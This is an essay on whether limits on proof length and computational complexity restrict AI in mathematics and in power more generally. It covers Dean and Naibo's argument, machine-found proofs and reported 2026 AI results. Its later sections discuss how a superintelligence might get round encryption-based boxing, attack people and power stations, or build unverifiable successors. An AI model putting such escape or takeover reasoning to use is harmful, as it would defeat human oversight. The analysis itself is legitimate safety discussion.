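In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, but progress was much slower. In the 1950s Martin Davis programmed a computer with Presburger's method for deciding statements about addition, and its best-known success was a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Dean and Naibo recount that even improved versions of the method failed in practice on very simple formulas. In 1973 the mathematician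 James Lighthill blamed such failures on a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of combinations to try grows so quickly that a faster computer hardly helps.

Michael Rabin made this complaint precise a year later, in a Stockholm address called "Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence". He started from a theorem he had just proved with Michael Fischer, that some true sentences about addition have only doubly exponential proofs. Rabin suggested that theorem-proving programs did badly because the task is hard, in which case better programming would not solve the problem. He thought any general-purpose prover would "very often, perhaps even almost always" encounter short sentences whose shortest proofs are impractically long.

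The Fischer–Rabin theorem doesn't support the last part, because it shows that hard sentences exist but not that they are common. Rabin, however, presented his conclusion only as a possibility. He also drew attention to a question the theorem doesn't answer: how hard are the sentences that people are likely to want to decide? Dean and Naibo know of no systematic attempt to answer it.

### Dean and Naibo's three premises

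Dean and Naibo brought Rabin's argument up to date in their 2024 preprint, which later appeared in the journal *Philosophia Mathematica*. They treat "is this statement provable?" as a single problem with infinitely many instances, one for each statement. Their premises are:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the computational complexity of the provability problem accurately measures how difficult it is to find them.
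2. For a wide range of formal systems, the provability problem has high complexity.
3. If a problem has such high complexity, then no hardware that we can build and use will decide arbitrary instances of it.

They conclude that AI will not make this central goal of mathematics substantially easier to reach.

The second premise rests on established theorems about ZFC, Presburger arithmetic and propositional logic. To support the third, Dean and Naibo consider whether new kinds of computer could avoid the difficulty. An imaginary machine that keeps creating more processors as it runs could solve many of these problems quickly, but a real machine has a fixed number. The chips that run neural networks also have a fixed number, so doing many multiplications at once speeds up the work by a limited factor but doesn't change how fast the difficulty grows.

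The second half of the first premise is much less secure. A problem can be hard in general and still have easy instances, and those may be the ones people care about. Dean and Naibo give the example of testing whether a number is prime. Mathematicians have long had an especially fast test for numbers of the form 2<sup>m</sup> − 1, but it does not help with most other numbers of the same size. Dean and Naibo say they would question the relevance of their own argument if the cases people care about turned out to be much easier than the worst case.

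When Dean and Naibo wrote, they knew of no famous open problem that a computer could reasonably be credited with solving. Computers had solved some less famous ones, but Dean and Naibo argued that the programs had used brute force and that the statements were existential, so one could see in advance that a search might settle them. Most famous problems have a more complicated logical form, and mathematicians have usually solved such problems with new concepts or with methods borrowed from other fields. Dean and Naibo therefore expected the influence of AI on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

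### Four results found by search

Their first case is a question that Herbert Robbins asked in the 1930s about the algebra of "or" and "not". He wanted to know whether three laws imply all the usual ones. Two of the laws say that order and grouping don't matter when several things are joined by "or". The third is

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x.

Steve Winker showed that it would be enough to find two expressions, s and t, for which the three laws imply that "s or t" equals s. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found such a pair, with a derivation of only 13 lines. The successful run took eight days and included about 2.6 million attempts to rewrite expressions.

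The second case has a short statement and a gigantic proof. A Pythagorean triple consists of three whole numbers with a<sup>2</sup> + b<sup>2</sup> = c<sup>2</sup>, such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

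They turned the question into a formula of propositional logic in which each number has a variable that is true if the number is red. They then used a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of the variables that make a formula true. The formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables after simplification, which gives about 10<sup>1127</sup> combinations of values. The solver ruled out enormous blocks of combinations at once, and it finished after about four years of processor time, spread over 800 cores. Its proof that no colouring works fills 200 terabytes.

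Heule used the same approach for a problem that goes back to Issai Schur's work in the 1910s. In 2017 he showed that five colours are enough to colour the numbers from 1 to 160 so that a, b and c never all have the same colour when a + b = c, but not enough for the numbers from 1 to 161. The proof takes up two petabytes, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits. It was checked by a program that has itself been formally proved correct.

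Heule and Kullmann suspect that the theorem about Pythagorean triples is an "alien truth", a statement that people can easily understand but whose every proof is too long for anyone to survey. If they are right, ordinary mathematics already contains short statements that have only very long proofs. But no one has ruled out a short proof. Even a two-petabyte proof would fit on about a hundred large hard drives, and a proof can be far too long for a person to read and still be tiny compared with the 10<sup>120</sup> operations of Lloyd's estimate.

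Dean and Naibo's last case involves a language model and the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, that contains no three different points whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n. For n = 8 there are about 10<sup>1975</sup> sets of points to consider.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch built cap sets by adding one point at a time, in an order chosen by a short program. In each round, a language model received two of the best programs so far, with their scores, and wrote a new one. After about 2.5 million rounds, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 points for n = 8, up from the previous record of 496. A similar search improved the general lower bound on the size of the largest cap set from 2.2180<sup>n</sup> to 2.2194<sup>n</sup>. Mathematicians had already proved, without a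 computer, that the largest cap set has at most 2.756<sup>n</sup> points.

The term "brute force" does not describe all of this well. FunSearch tried 2.5 million programs in a space of 10<sup>1975</sup> sets, and Dean and Naibo themselves ask why searching such a small part of the space was enough.

The claim about logical form has a similar weakness. They count the Robbins problem as existential because it asks whether a derivation exists, but one can ask the same about any statement, as they acknowledge. The cap-set bound holds for every n, so it is a universal statement, yet a search could prove it because an earlier theorem had shown that a single finite object would be enough. The logical form of a question doesn't reliably show whether a search can answer it, since a lemma can change the form.

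### The unit-distance conjecture

In May 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a large language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

Suppose we place n points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. For a suitably scaled square grid, the count divided by n grows without limit as n increases, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives substantially more pairs, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs is less than n<sup>1+ε</sup> once n is large enough.

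A computer can count the pairs in any given arrangement, but no single arrangement can refute a claim about what happens once n is large enough. A disproof needs a construction that works for infinitely many n and a general argument that it does. This result therefore doesn't fit Dean and Naibo's description of what computers can settle.

### The Navier–Stokes equations with an external force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, is to determine whether these equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Dean and Naibo had listed this problem among the famous open questions.

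The official description contains four statements, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. Under statements A and B, the flow always stays smooth if no external force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, the flow can break down, and a smooth external force may act on the fluid. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern a flow that repeats at regular intervals in every direction.

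On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards and stretches. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite even though its speed grows without limit. The proof doesn't show that this can happen without an external force.

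The overall strategy came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they build a solution from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow driven by a smooth force. The combined flow breaks down, as intended, but the combined force is not smooth, so their results did not meet the conditions of the prize. The remaining task was to find a sequence of layers whose combined force stays smooth.

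OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. It gave all the open Millennium problems to groups of AI agents, which ran on an unreleased model and could read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of these agents soon showed that the Euler equations, the version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids without viscosity, can break down without any external force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and passed useful ideas between the groups.

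The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and succeeded about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. The paper is about 166 pages long. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars.

Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from the pair's use of its models. OpenAI says it saw none of their work but cannot rule out that anonymised usage data helped to train its models.

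The ten thousand agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on Navier–Stokes, far too few for a brute-force search. Even if every token had been a complete candidate proof, a blind search of that size would have covered only every possible text of 36 bits, or four and a half characters. Nearly all the narrowing of the search must therefore have come from what the model had learned, from the literature and from the instructions it received.

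The checking has been less straightforward than OpenAI's announcement suggested. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the paper and found that their proofs differ. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

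So there is good reason to believe the result, although the paper needs checking separately. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, said he was thrilled that it had been solved. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when International Business Times published *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* in September.

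### Claims from October and November 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, and Understanding AI counts them as 706 significant results. More claims followed on 26 October and 20 November. The table shows how far outsiders had checked the main claims, as of the latest reports from November. For the 20 November claims, it draws on *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) and *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, both from Hindustan Times.

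| Claim | Announced | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breaks down with a smooth external force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean accepts a proof, but it differs from the one in the paper |
| 722 manuscripts on many subjects (OpenAI) | 6 October | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI says that the others could contain errors |
| The Kakeya conjecture is true in every dimension (OpenAI) | 26 October | Proof released for experts to study |
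| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI) | 26 October | Proof released for experts to study |
| Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considers it |
| Navier–Stokes breaks down without an external force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | No outside check; a numerical certificate that the proof needs is still unreleased |
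| The Riemann hypothesis is true (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Outside specialists have certified the Lean proof |

The second Navier–Stokes claim would go further than OpenAI's, because it concerns a fluid with no external force acting on it. If it is correct, it would answer the question most people have in mind when they ask whether the equations can break down.

The claim about the Exponential Time Hypothesis bears directly on Dean and Naibo's argument. The hypothesis concerns a restricted form of the problem that SAT solvers work on, in which every condition in a formula involves at most three variables. The hypothesis is that, for some δ > 0, no algorithm can solve the problem for all such formulas with n variables in fewer than about 2<sup>δn</sup> steps. A disproof would mean that for every δ > 0, however small, some algorithm solves it in at most about 2<sup>δn</sup> steps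 when n is large.

This would not show that P equals NP. An algorithm that took 2<sup>n/log n</sup> steps, with logarithms to base 2, would refute the hypothesis but still need about 2<sup>753</sup> steps for 10,000 variables. Refuting the hypothesis also wouldn't affect the Fischer–Rabin theorem, which depends on no unproved assumption. But many researchers had trusted the hypothesis for years. If it is false, we should be less confident about other unproved beliefs that certain problems are hard, including some that support Dean and Naibo's third premise.

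### The Riemann hypothesis

Dean and Naibo cited the Riemann hypothesis as a statement that a search for examples could not prove, because it is equivalent to a universal statement about whole numbers, as Georg Kreisel showed in the 1950s. They also quoted Art Quaife's 1992 prediction that the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture would one day be "fair game" for automated reasoning programs. They did not rule this out, but thought it might be a long way off.

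Many others expected a long wait. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with good track records estimated a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Alpöge says he chose the approach to the proof and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the right length for a chain of mathematical transformations. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and warns that his summary of them might make no sense. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the collaboration produced more than 250,000 pages.

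None of this casts much doubt on the result. Two of the programs that accepted the proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. According to unwire.hk, the verified theorems include a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, for functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming one of these hypotheses, and those theorems no longer need the assumption.

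### Which premise fails

These results don't affect Dean and Naibo's second premise, because it rests on theorems. The third premise also mostly holds, since it concerns arbitrary instances, and no machine can decide for every statement whether it is provable in ZFC.

The weak point in Dean and Naibo's argument is the claim that the complexity of the whole provability problem accurately measures how hard it is to find the proofs mathematicians want. The provability problem for ZFC is as undecidable now as it was in 1974, yet particular famous statements have become far easier to prove, so its complexity can't accurately measure that difficulty. By their own test, we should now question how relevant their argument is to the problems people care about.

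The theorems also apply only to programs that must always give the right answer. Rabin's general-purpose prover had to handle every sentence, so a few extremely hard sentences were enough to make its worst-case performance terrible. OpenAI's agents didn't have to handle every sentence. A program that proves some statements and gives up on the rest can be extremely useful, and theorems about the worst case don't determine how many it will prove.

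Human mathematicians have always worked in this way. They have no general method for deciding what is provable either, and Dean and Naibo say that the task is hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for humans. People have still solved many hard problems, so the complexity of the provability problem was never a good reason to expect machines to fail to settle major questions.

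A defender of the argument could reply that the solved problems are a biased sample, because companies announce their successes and rarely mention their failures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoided this bias by testing models on a fixed list of 68 open problems posed by Erdős. With a fixed budget, the best model solved two. So finding proofs is still usually difficult, even for systems that can occasionally solve a famous problem. But this is a much weaker claim than Rabin's, and better models or a larger budget could quickly raise the number solved.

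The results of 2026 give no evidence against the existence of infeasible proofs, since only problems with feasible proofs get solved.

### Why a failed attempt says little about proof length

It would be just as wrong to take Epoch AI's 66 unsolved problems as evidence that some proofs are too long. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, offers a definition that helps to explain why. For a machine M, a statement T and a computing budget B, he considers the probability

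p<sub>M</sub>(T | B) = Pr(M proves T within budget B).

The machine's "horizon" is the set of statements for which this probability reaches a chosen level, such as 50%. Independent statements and statements with only infeasible proofs are always outside the horizon. A statement with a one-page proof is also outside it if the machine is unlikely to find the idea the proof needs.

Runge proposes measuring the horizon with theorems that people have proved but the machine has not seen. All of these have feasible proofs, so when a machine fails on one, the length of the shortest proof can't be an insurmountable obstacle.

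A single failure by a model to prove a statement is only weak evidence that all its proofs are infeasible. Suppose we think a statement is equally likely to have a short proof or to have only infeasible ones, and that a model would find a short proof 3% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that all the proofs are infeasible rises from 50% to only 50.8%. A hundred independent failures would raise it to about 95%, but repeated attempts by the same model are not independent, because a model that lacks the necessary idea may fail every time.

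Such failures have happened. Before EQP solved the Robbins problem, McCune spent weeks on unsuccessful runs with other settings, although the proof had only 13 lines. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents tried the Riemann hypothesis and the other open Millennium problems, and OpenAI reported no proof of the hypothesis before moving agents to Navier–Stokes. Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis about ten weeks later.

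A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that the shortest proof is at most that long, but a failed search would show that the shortest proof is longer than some limit only if the search had checked every text up to that limit. No physical machine can do that for texts longer than a line or two.

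## Whether a limit on proof is a limit on capability

Suppose some questions people care about have only infeasible proofs. A superintelligence could not settle them, but it might still be able to design weapons, run companies or win elections. But some skeptics of AI risk argue that the limits of computation would make such a machine much weaker than people fear.

### From hard problems to weak machines

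These critics usually start from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and seldom rely on proof length alone. The theory covers many hard problems besides finding proofs.

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the argument in order to attack it. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. Most problems that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to families that get steeply harder as they grow.
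2. Every agent can therefore solve only small problems from these families, and the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
3. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
4. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run, even added up over all AI systems.

The writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to machines that design better machines. Suppose the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can put in twice the effort, so it can design a mind √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team. That is only 70% of the AI's own level, so progress would stop. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, concluded that because extremely hard mathematical problems exist, people who work on them need never fear running out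 of work.

Keith Adams, who helped to start the AI laboratory FAIR, makes the best general case that hard problems would limit a superintelligence in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about what intelligence can achieve, because the word has no agreed mathematical meaning. Hardness does have one, and a result about the hardness of a problem covers every possible algorithm, however clever its inventor, and every kind of computer we know how to build. Adams says a superintelligence would face hard problems just as we do, and engineers could deliberately put more of them in its way. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that it could compute anything, and then discuss whether it could seize the power grid. Cryptography already relies on hard problems, since a thief without the key has to solve one, and being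 more intelligent doesn't make it easier.

Adams wants anyone who proposes drastic measures, such as banning AI research, to offer a theory as rigorous as complexity theory. He is right that "superintelligence" is a vague term and that stories about it often include impossible feats. But his examples of hardness depend on the conjecture that P differs from NP. Hardness is also a property of whole families of problems, whereas the danger from a machine depends on how well it does particular tasks compared with people. We can measure that performance without defining intelligence, as chess ratings do.

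### Particular problems and approximate answers

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. If P differs from NP, no fast algorithm can do this for every list. Yet Gwern points out that people have found the shortest route for a list of 85,900 cities. Such a list has more than 10<sup>386,000</sup> possible routes. The programs that solve these problems prove that every route in some huge group is too long, then discard the group without checking each route.

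A delivery company can also manage with a route that is nearly the shortest. For a list of 1,904,711 cities around the world, someone had found a route by 2007 that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. Nobody knows the shortest route, so this percentage comes from comparing the route found with a lower limit on the length of all routes.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that an agent can often avoid the hard problem. For example, a warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, so Gwern suggests putting barcodes on the floor. An agent can also avoid many questions with infeasible proofs. An engineer who needs a program that halts can write a different program instead of finding out whether Antihydra halts.

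### Problems that are hard in practice too

A complexity theorist could fairly answer that many problems stay hard after all these adjustments. Airlines have worked on flight scheduling for decades and probably still fall well short of the best schedules.

Good approximations can be as hard to find as exact answers. One example is a logical formula made up of conditions such as "x or y or not z", each with three different variables. Setting each variable to true or false at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably larger fraction, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once.

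Hard cases need not be rare either. Encryption would be useless if only a few keys were hard to find, so cryptographers look for problems that are hard for nearly every key. These problems must also be easy for anyone who has the key. Problems that arise in nature don't have to meet that condition, and some may be harder still.

Gwern's point about better hardware also applies only weakly to blind proof search. He expects optimised code and specialised chips to let an AI solve problems several times larger than its rivals can. A thousandfold gain in speed does allow problems about 32 times larger if the work grows with the square of a problem's size, but in blind proof search it allows texts only about ten bits longer.

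A superintelligence would not be omnipotent. It might be unable to predict how a country would react to a political plan, for example. But it might not need a perfect prediction, since its human opponents wouldn't have one either.

### When a small advantage is enough

Small advantages add up when a contest has many rounds. A player with a 55% chance of winning each of a thousand independent games has a 99.9% chance of winning most of them. Gwern gives the example of the chess program Komodo, whose 2016 rating implies that it would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would have won 99.8% of five-game matches. An edge matters less in a contest that happens once and depends largely on luck, as some wars do.

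Naam's calculation holds the supply of computing power fixed. Even if difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, an AI with a hundred times the resources could design a mind ten times as intelligent. It could also make a mind as intelligent as itself with almost no effort, by copying itself. Gwern adds that progress would matter even if it eventually stopped, as long as it stopped above the human level.

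He compares this to the evolution of brains. A human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. Humans still have enormously more power over the world than cats. This is only an analogy, since neuron counts are a crude measure of ability, but it shows that very large effects are possible despite diminishing returns.

Capability also depends on how many skilled agents there are. A human Go champion needs more than fifteen years of training, while a trained program can run on another computer as soon as someone copies the file.

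### Solving Go and winning at Go

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, each trying to surround more territory. Solving Go means finding out who wins if both sides play perfectly. There are about 2.1 × 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, so a computer that examined each one would need far more than Lloyd's estimate of 10<sup>120</sup> operations for the universe. In 2002 a program solved Go on a board of 5 by 5 points, which has only about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> legal positions.

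The full game may still be feasible to solve despite its number of positions. Draughts (checkers) has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues used about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations to prove that it is a draw. They didn't have to examine every position, because showing that a player can avoid losing requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

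A very short proof shows that Black can always get at least a draw in Go under rules that give White no extra points, but it doesn't show which moves Black should play. Suppose White could always win. Black could pass on the first turn, which would put White in Black's original position, and then win using White's method. If White passed too, the game would be a draw. Either way White would not win, which contradicts the assumption.

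Playing Go well doesn't require solving it. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one, and later programs are much stronger. AlphaGo's neural networks picked out promising moves and estimated who was ahead, so it had to search only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. It did not prove that any of its moves were the best.

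Imperfect play can leave weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15 with a strategy that another program had discovered. A superintelligence might have similar blind spots, but it would be risky to count on finding them in time.

Myhrvold noted that computers already played chess and Go at a superhuman level. As Gwern observes, those games are hard in much the same sense as the mathematics that Myhrvold expected to remain out of reach. The 2026 results have also weakened Myhrvold's prediction about mathematics.

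### Systems that nobody can model

A critic could object that Go has fixed rules and the real world does not. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human-level AI is impossible for this reason. Their argument rests on the limits of modelling rather than of computing resources. They say that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a human mind or of the open world in which it acts.

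Landgrebe and Smith emphasise that such systems are non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages over many cases may not tell you what will happen in one case over time. They illustrate this with a bet that multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average gain is 5% per round, so after 100 rounds players have on average about 130 times their original stake. But a win and a loss multiply your money by 0.9, so someone with 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a percent of their stake left. They conclude that a machine trained on past data has no guarantee of success when the world changes.

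That is true, but people manage without such a guarantee too. A machine also doesn't need a model of the human brain to do what people do. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, but nobody is trying to build AI that way.

Landgrebe and Smith also distrust test scores, because the answers to many tests appear in the data used to train AI models. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol, since nobody could have published the winning moves in advance.

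### A limit that humans share

If no reasoner can feasibly prove a statement, that limit gives humans no advantage over a superintelligence, because they can't prove it either. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, but would only need better rules of thumb than ours. Aaronson has made the same point about Gödel's and Turing's theorems, which rule out infallible methods but not machines that are as good as humans or better.

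A shared limit does help whoever benefits when a problem stays unsolved, and this exception is the best part of Adams's case. For example, two people who encrypt their messages need everyone else to fail to break the code, but they don't have to break it themselves.

### Lucas and Penrose's exemption for humans

Humans would have an advantage if Gödel's limit applied to machines but not to them. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this is the case, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes Lucas's reasoning, which goes roughly as follows:

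1. Suppose your mind is equivalent to some machine. The arithmetical statements the machine can prove are the theorems of a formal system S.
2. By Gödel's first theorem, there is a true sentence that S cannot prove.
3. The machine therefore cannot prove this sentence, but you can see that it is true.
4. So your mind is not equivalent to that machine, and the same argument works for any other machine.

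The usual reply is that step 3 assumes too much. Gödel's theorem shows that the sentence is true if S is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the sentence is true, you would have to know that S is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent machine of this kind can't prove that its own system is consistent, and neither can you if you are such a machine.

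Lucas answered that people are not inconsistent in the relevant sense, because they correct their contradictions when they notice them. But they may not notice. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, published axioms that contradicted each other and learned of it only when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Even if he is right, assuming consistency is different from knowing it, and a machine could make the same assumption.

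Paul Benacerraf also objected in 1967 that if the mind is a machine, its formal system may be so complicated that we could never write down its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it is true. C. H. Whiteley had replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but it would be odd to conclude that everyone else has a better mind.

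Most logicians who have written about Penrose's argument reject it. His further claim, that consciousness depends on quantum processes, would need evidence from physics and biology, which Gödel's theorem does not provide.

### Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem about trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a narrower result that doesn't exempt humans from Gödel's theorem. Their paper also appeared at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. They show that no AI system can have all of these properties:

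- Accuracy: the system never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know".
- Trust: some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- Human-level reasoning: if a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem.

In the simplest case, the system A always gives an answer, always gives the same answer to the same question, and has the task of saying whether programs halt. Write a program Q that runs A on the question "Does Q halt?" If A's answer is "yes", Q goes into an endless loop. If A gives any other answer, Q stops at once. The proof then takes three steps:

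1. If A answered "yes", Q would run forever and the answer would be wrong. An accurate system therefore never answers "yes".
2. Since A doesn't answer "yes", Q stops.
3. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that Q halts, which A can never correctly report.

They also prove a version with a time limit, which resembles Gödel's length sentence. For any number T, there is a program that doesn't stop within T steps, but A can't establish this in much less than T steps. Anyone who trusts A has a short proof that the program doesn't stop within T steps. If T is 10<sup>130</sup>, no physical machine could run A long enough to establish this.

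Further versions cover planning and detecting programs that enter harmful states. Another requires A to be calibrated instead of perfectly accurate, meaning that its stated probabilities must be within 25 percentage points of the true ones. Even then, some program provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but A always declines to answer.

The mathematics looks sound, but its importance depends heavily on the definitions. The human proof that Q halts assumes that A is accurate, much as the short proof of Gödel's length sentence assumes that PA is consistent. A could be able to prove that if A is accurate, then Q halts. But it can't answer that Q halts, because Q is built to make that answer false.

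The proof doesn't depend on the people being human. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could also work out that Q halts, and someone could then write a similar program to defeat the second system.

The theorem can apply to people. Suppose Alice always answers within an hour, never makes a mistake, and reasons in a way that a computer could simulate. Someone could write a program that simulates her and does the opposite of what she predicts. Her friend Bob, who trusts her, could prove that the program halts, but Alice could never correctly say so. Alice would lack human-level reasoning by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition. A definition that excludes a person who never makes a mistake is too strict to be much use for judging practical ability.

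Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system affected by their theorem could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They also consider training a new system to get Q right, but the new system would have its own problem program. They suggest that such self-reference may come up in practice once general-purpose systems run one another. If it does, an accurate program checker will have to answer "don't know" about some programs that contain it.

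### Breaking encryption

Even a superintelligence could not break some encryption. With a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter of a message by a random amount, and only the sender and the recipient know the list of shifts, which they never use again. An eavesdropper could try every possible list, but the same five letters would decode to "north" with one list and "south" with another. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s, without any assumption about P and NP, that the intercepted text reveals nothing about the message except its length.

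A one-time pad needs a secret key as long as the message, so most encryption uses shorter keys and relies on the unproved assumption that it is hard to break. Well-designed ciphers with 256-bit keys will probably remain secure, but a superintelligence might find a weakness that people have missed.

A superintelligence might also get a message without breaking the cipher. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used, such as tampering with computers during shipping, tapping the cables between data centres and obtaining keys through legal orders. The sender and recipient must be able to read the message, so an attacker can try to read it at either end. This limits Adams's proposal for boxing in AI. Encryption can keep a secret, but people and power stations have to interact with the world, so a superintelligence could find other ways to attack them.

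### Forecasting chaotic systems

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's limit on proof with a limit on prediction. In a chaotic system, a small error δ in measuring the starting state grows to about δe<sup>λt</sup> after a time t, where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. If the largest acceptable error is Δ, a forecast is useful for a time of about

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

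Much better measurements extend a forecast of the planets' positions only a little, because errors grow exponentially. In 1989 Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the predicted positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, in 100 million years. Measuring the position a billion times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 90 million years.

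A superintelligence would face this limit on forecasting chaotic systems however fast it could think, because it would lack information about the starting state. But chaos has no direct connection with proof length, since a system could be impossible to forecast even if every mathematical question had a short proof.

Sometimes an agent can control what it can't predict. Gwern quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture by von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A ship's captain can't forecast every wave, but she can keep correcting her course. This works when corrections take effect quickly and their results are clear. It wouldn't work for preventing a storm next month with a small push today, because choosing the right push would require a forecast that nobody can make.

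### Checking arbitrary programs

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof.

Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program computes the square of the number it receives. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then squares the number it received. The new program computes squares if M halts on w, and otherwise never prints anything. The algorithm could therefore decide whether any program halts on any input, which Turing proved impossible.

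A superintelligence therefore couldn't have a test that correctly sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones. This is less of an obstacle for someone who can choose which programs to run, because they can refuse any program that comes without a proof that it meets its specification. In 2009 a group in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which they had designed with the proof in mind. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof has about 200,000 lines.

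Today's large AI models don't come with a proof of how they will behave. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody designed those numbers to make a proof possible. A superintelligence that wanted to build a successor could choose a design it could verify, or risk using one it couldn't. People who want a guarantee before they switch on such a system can't take that risk.
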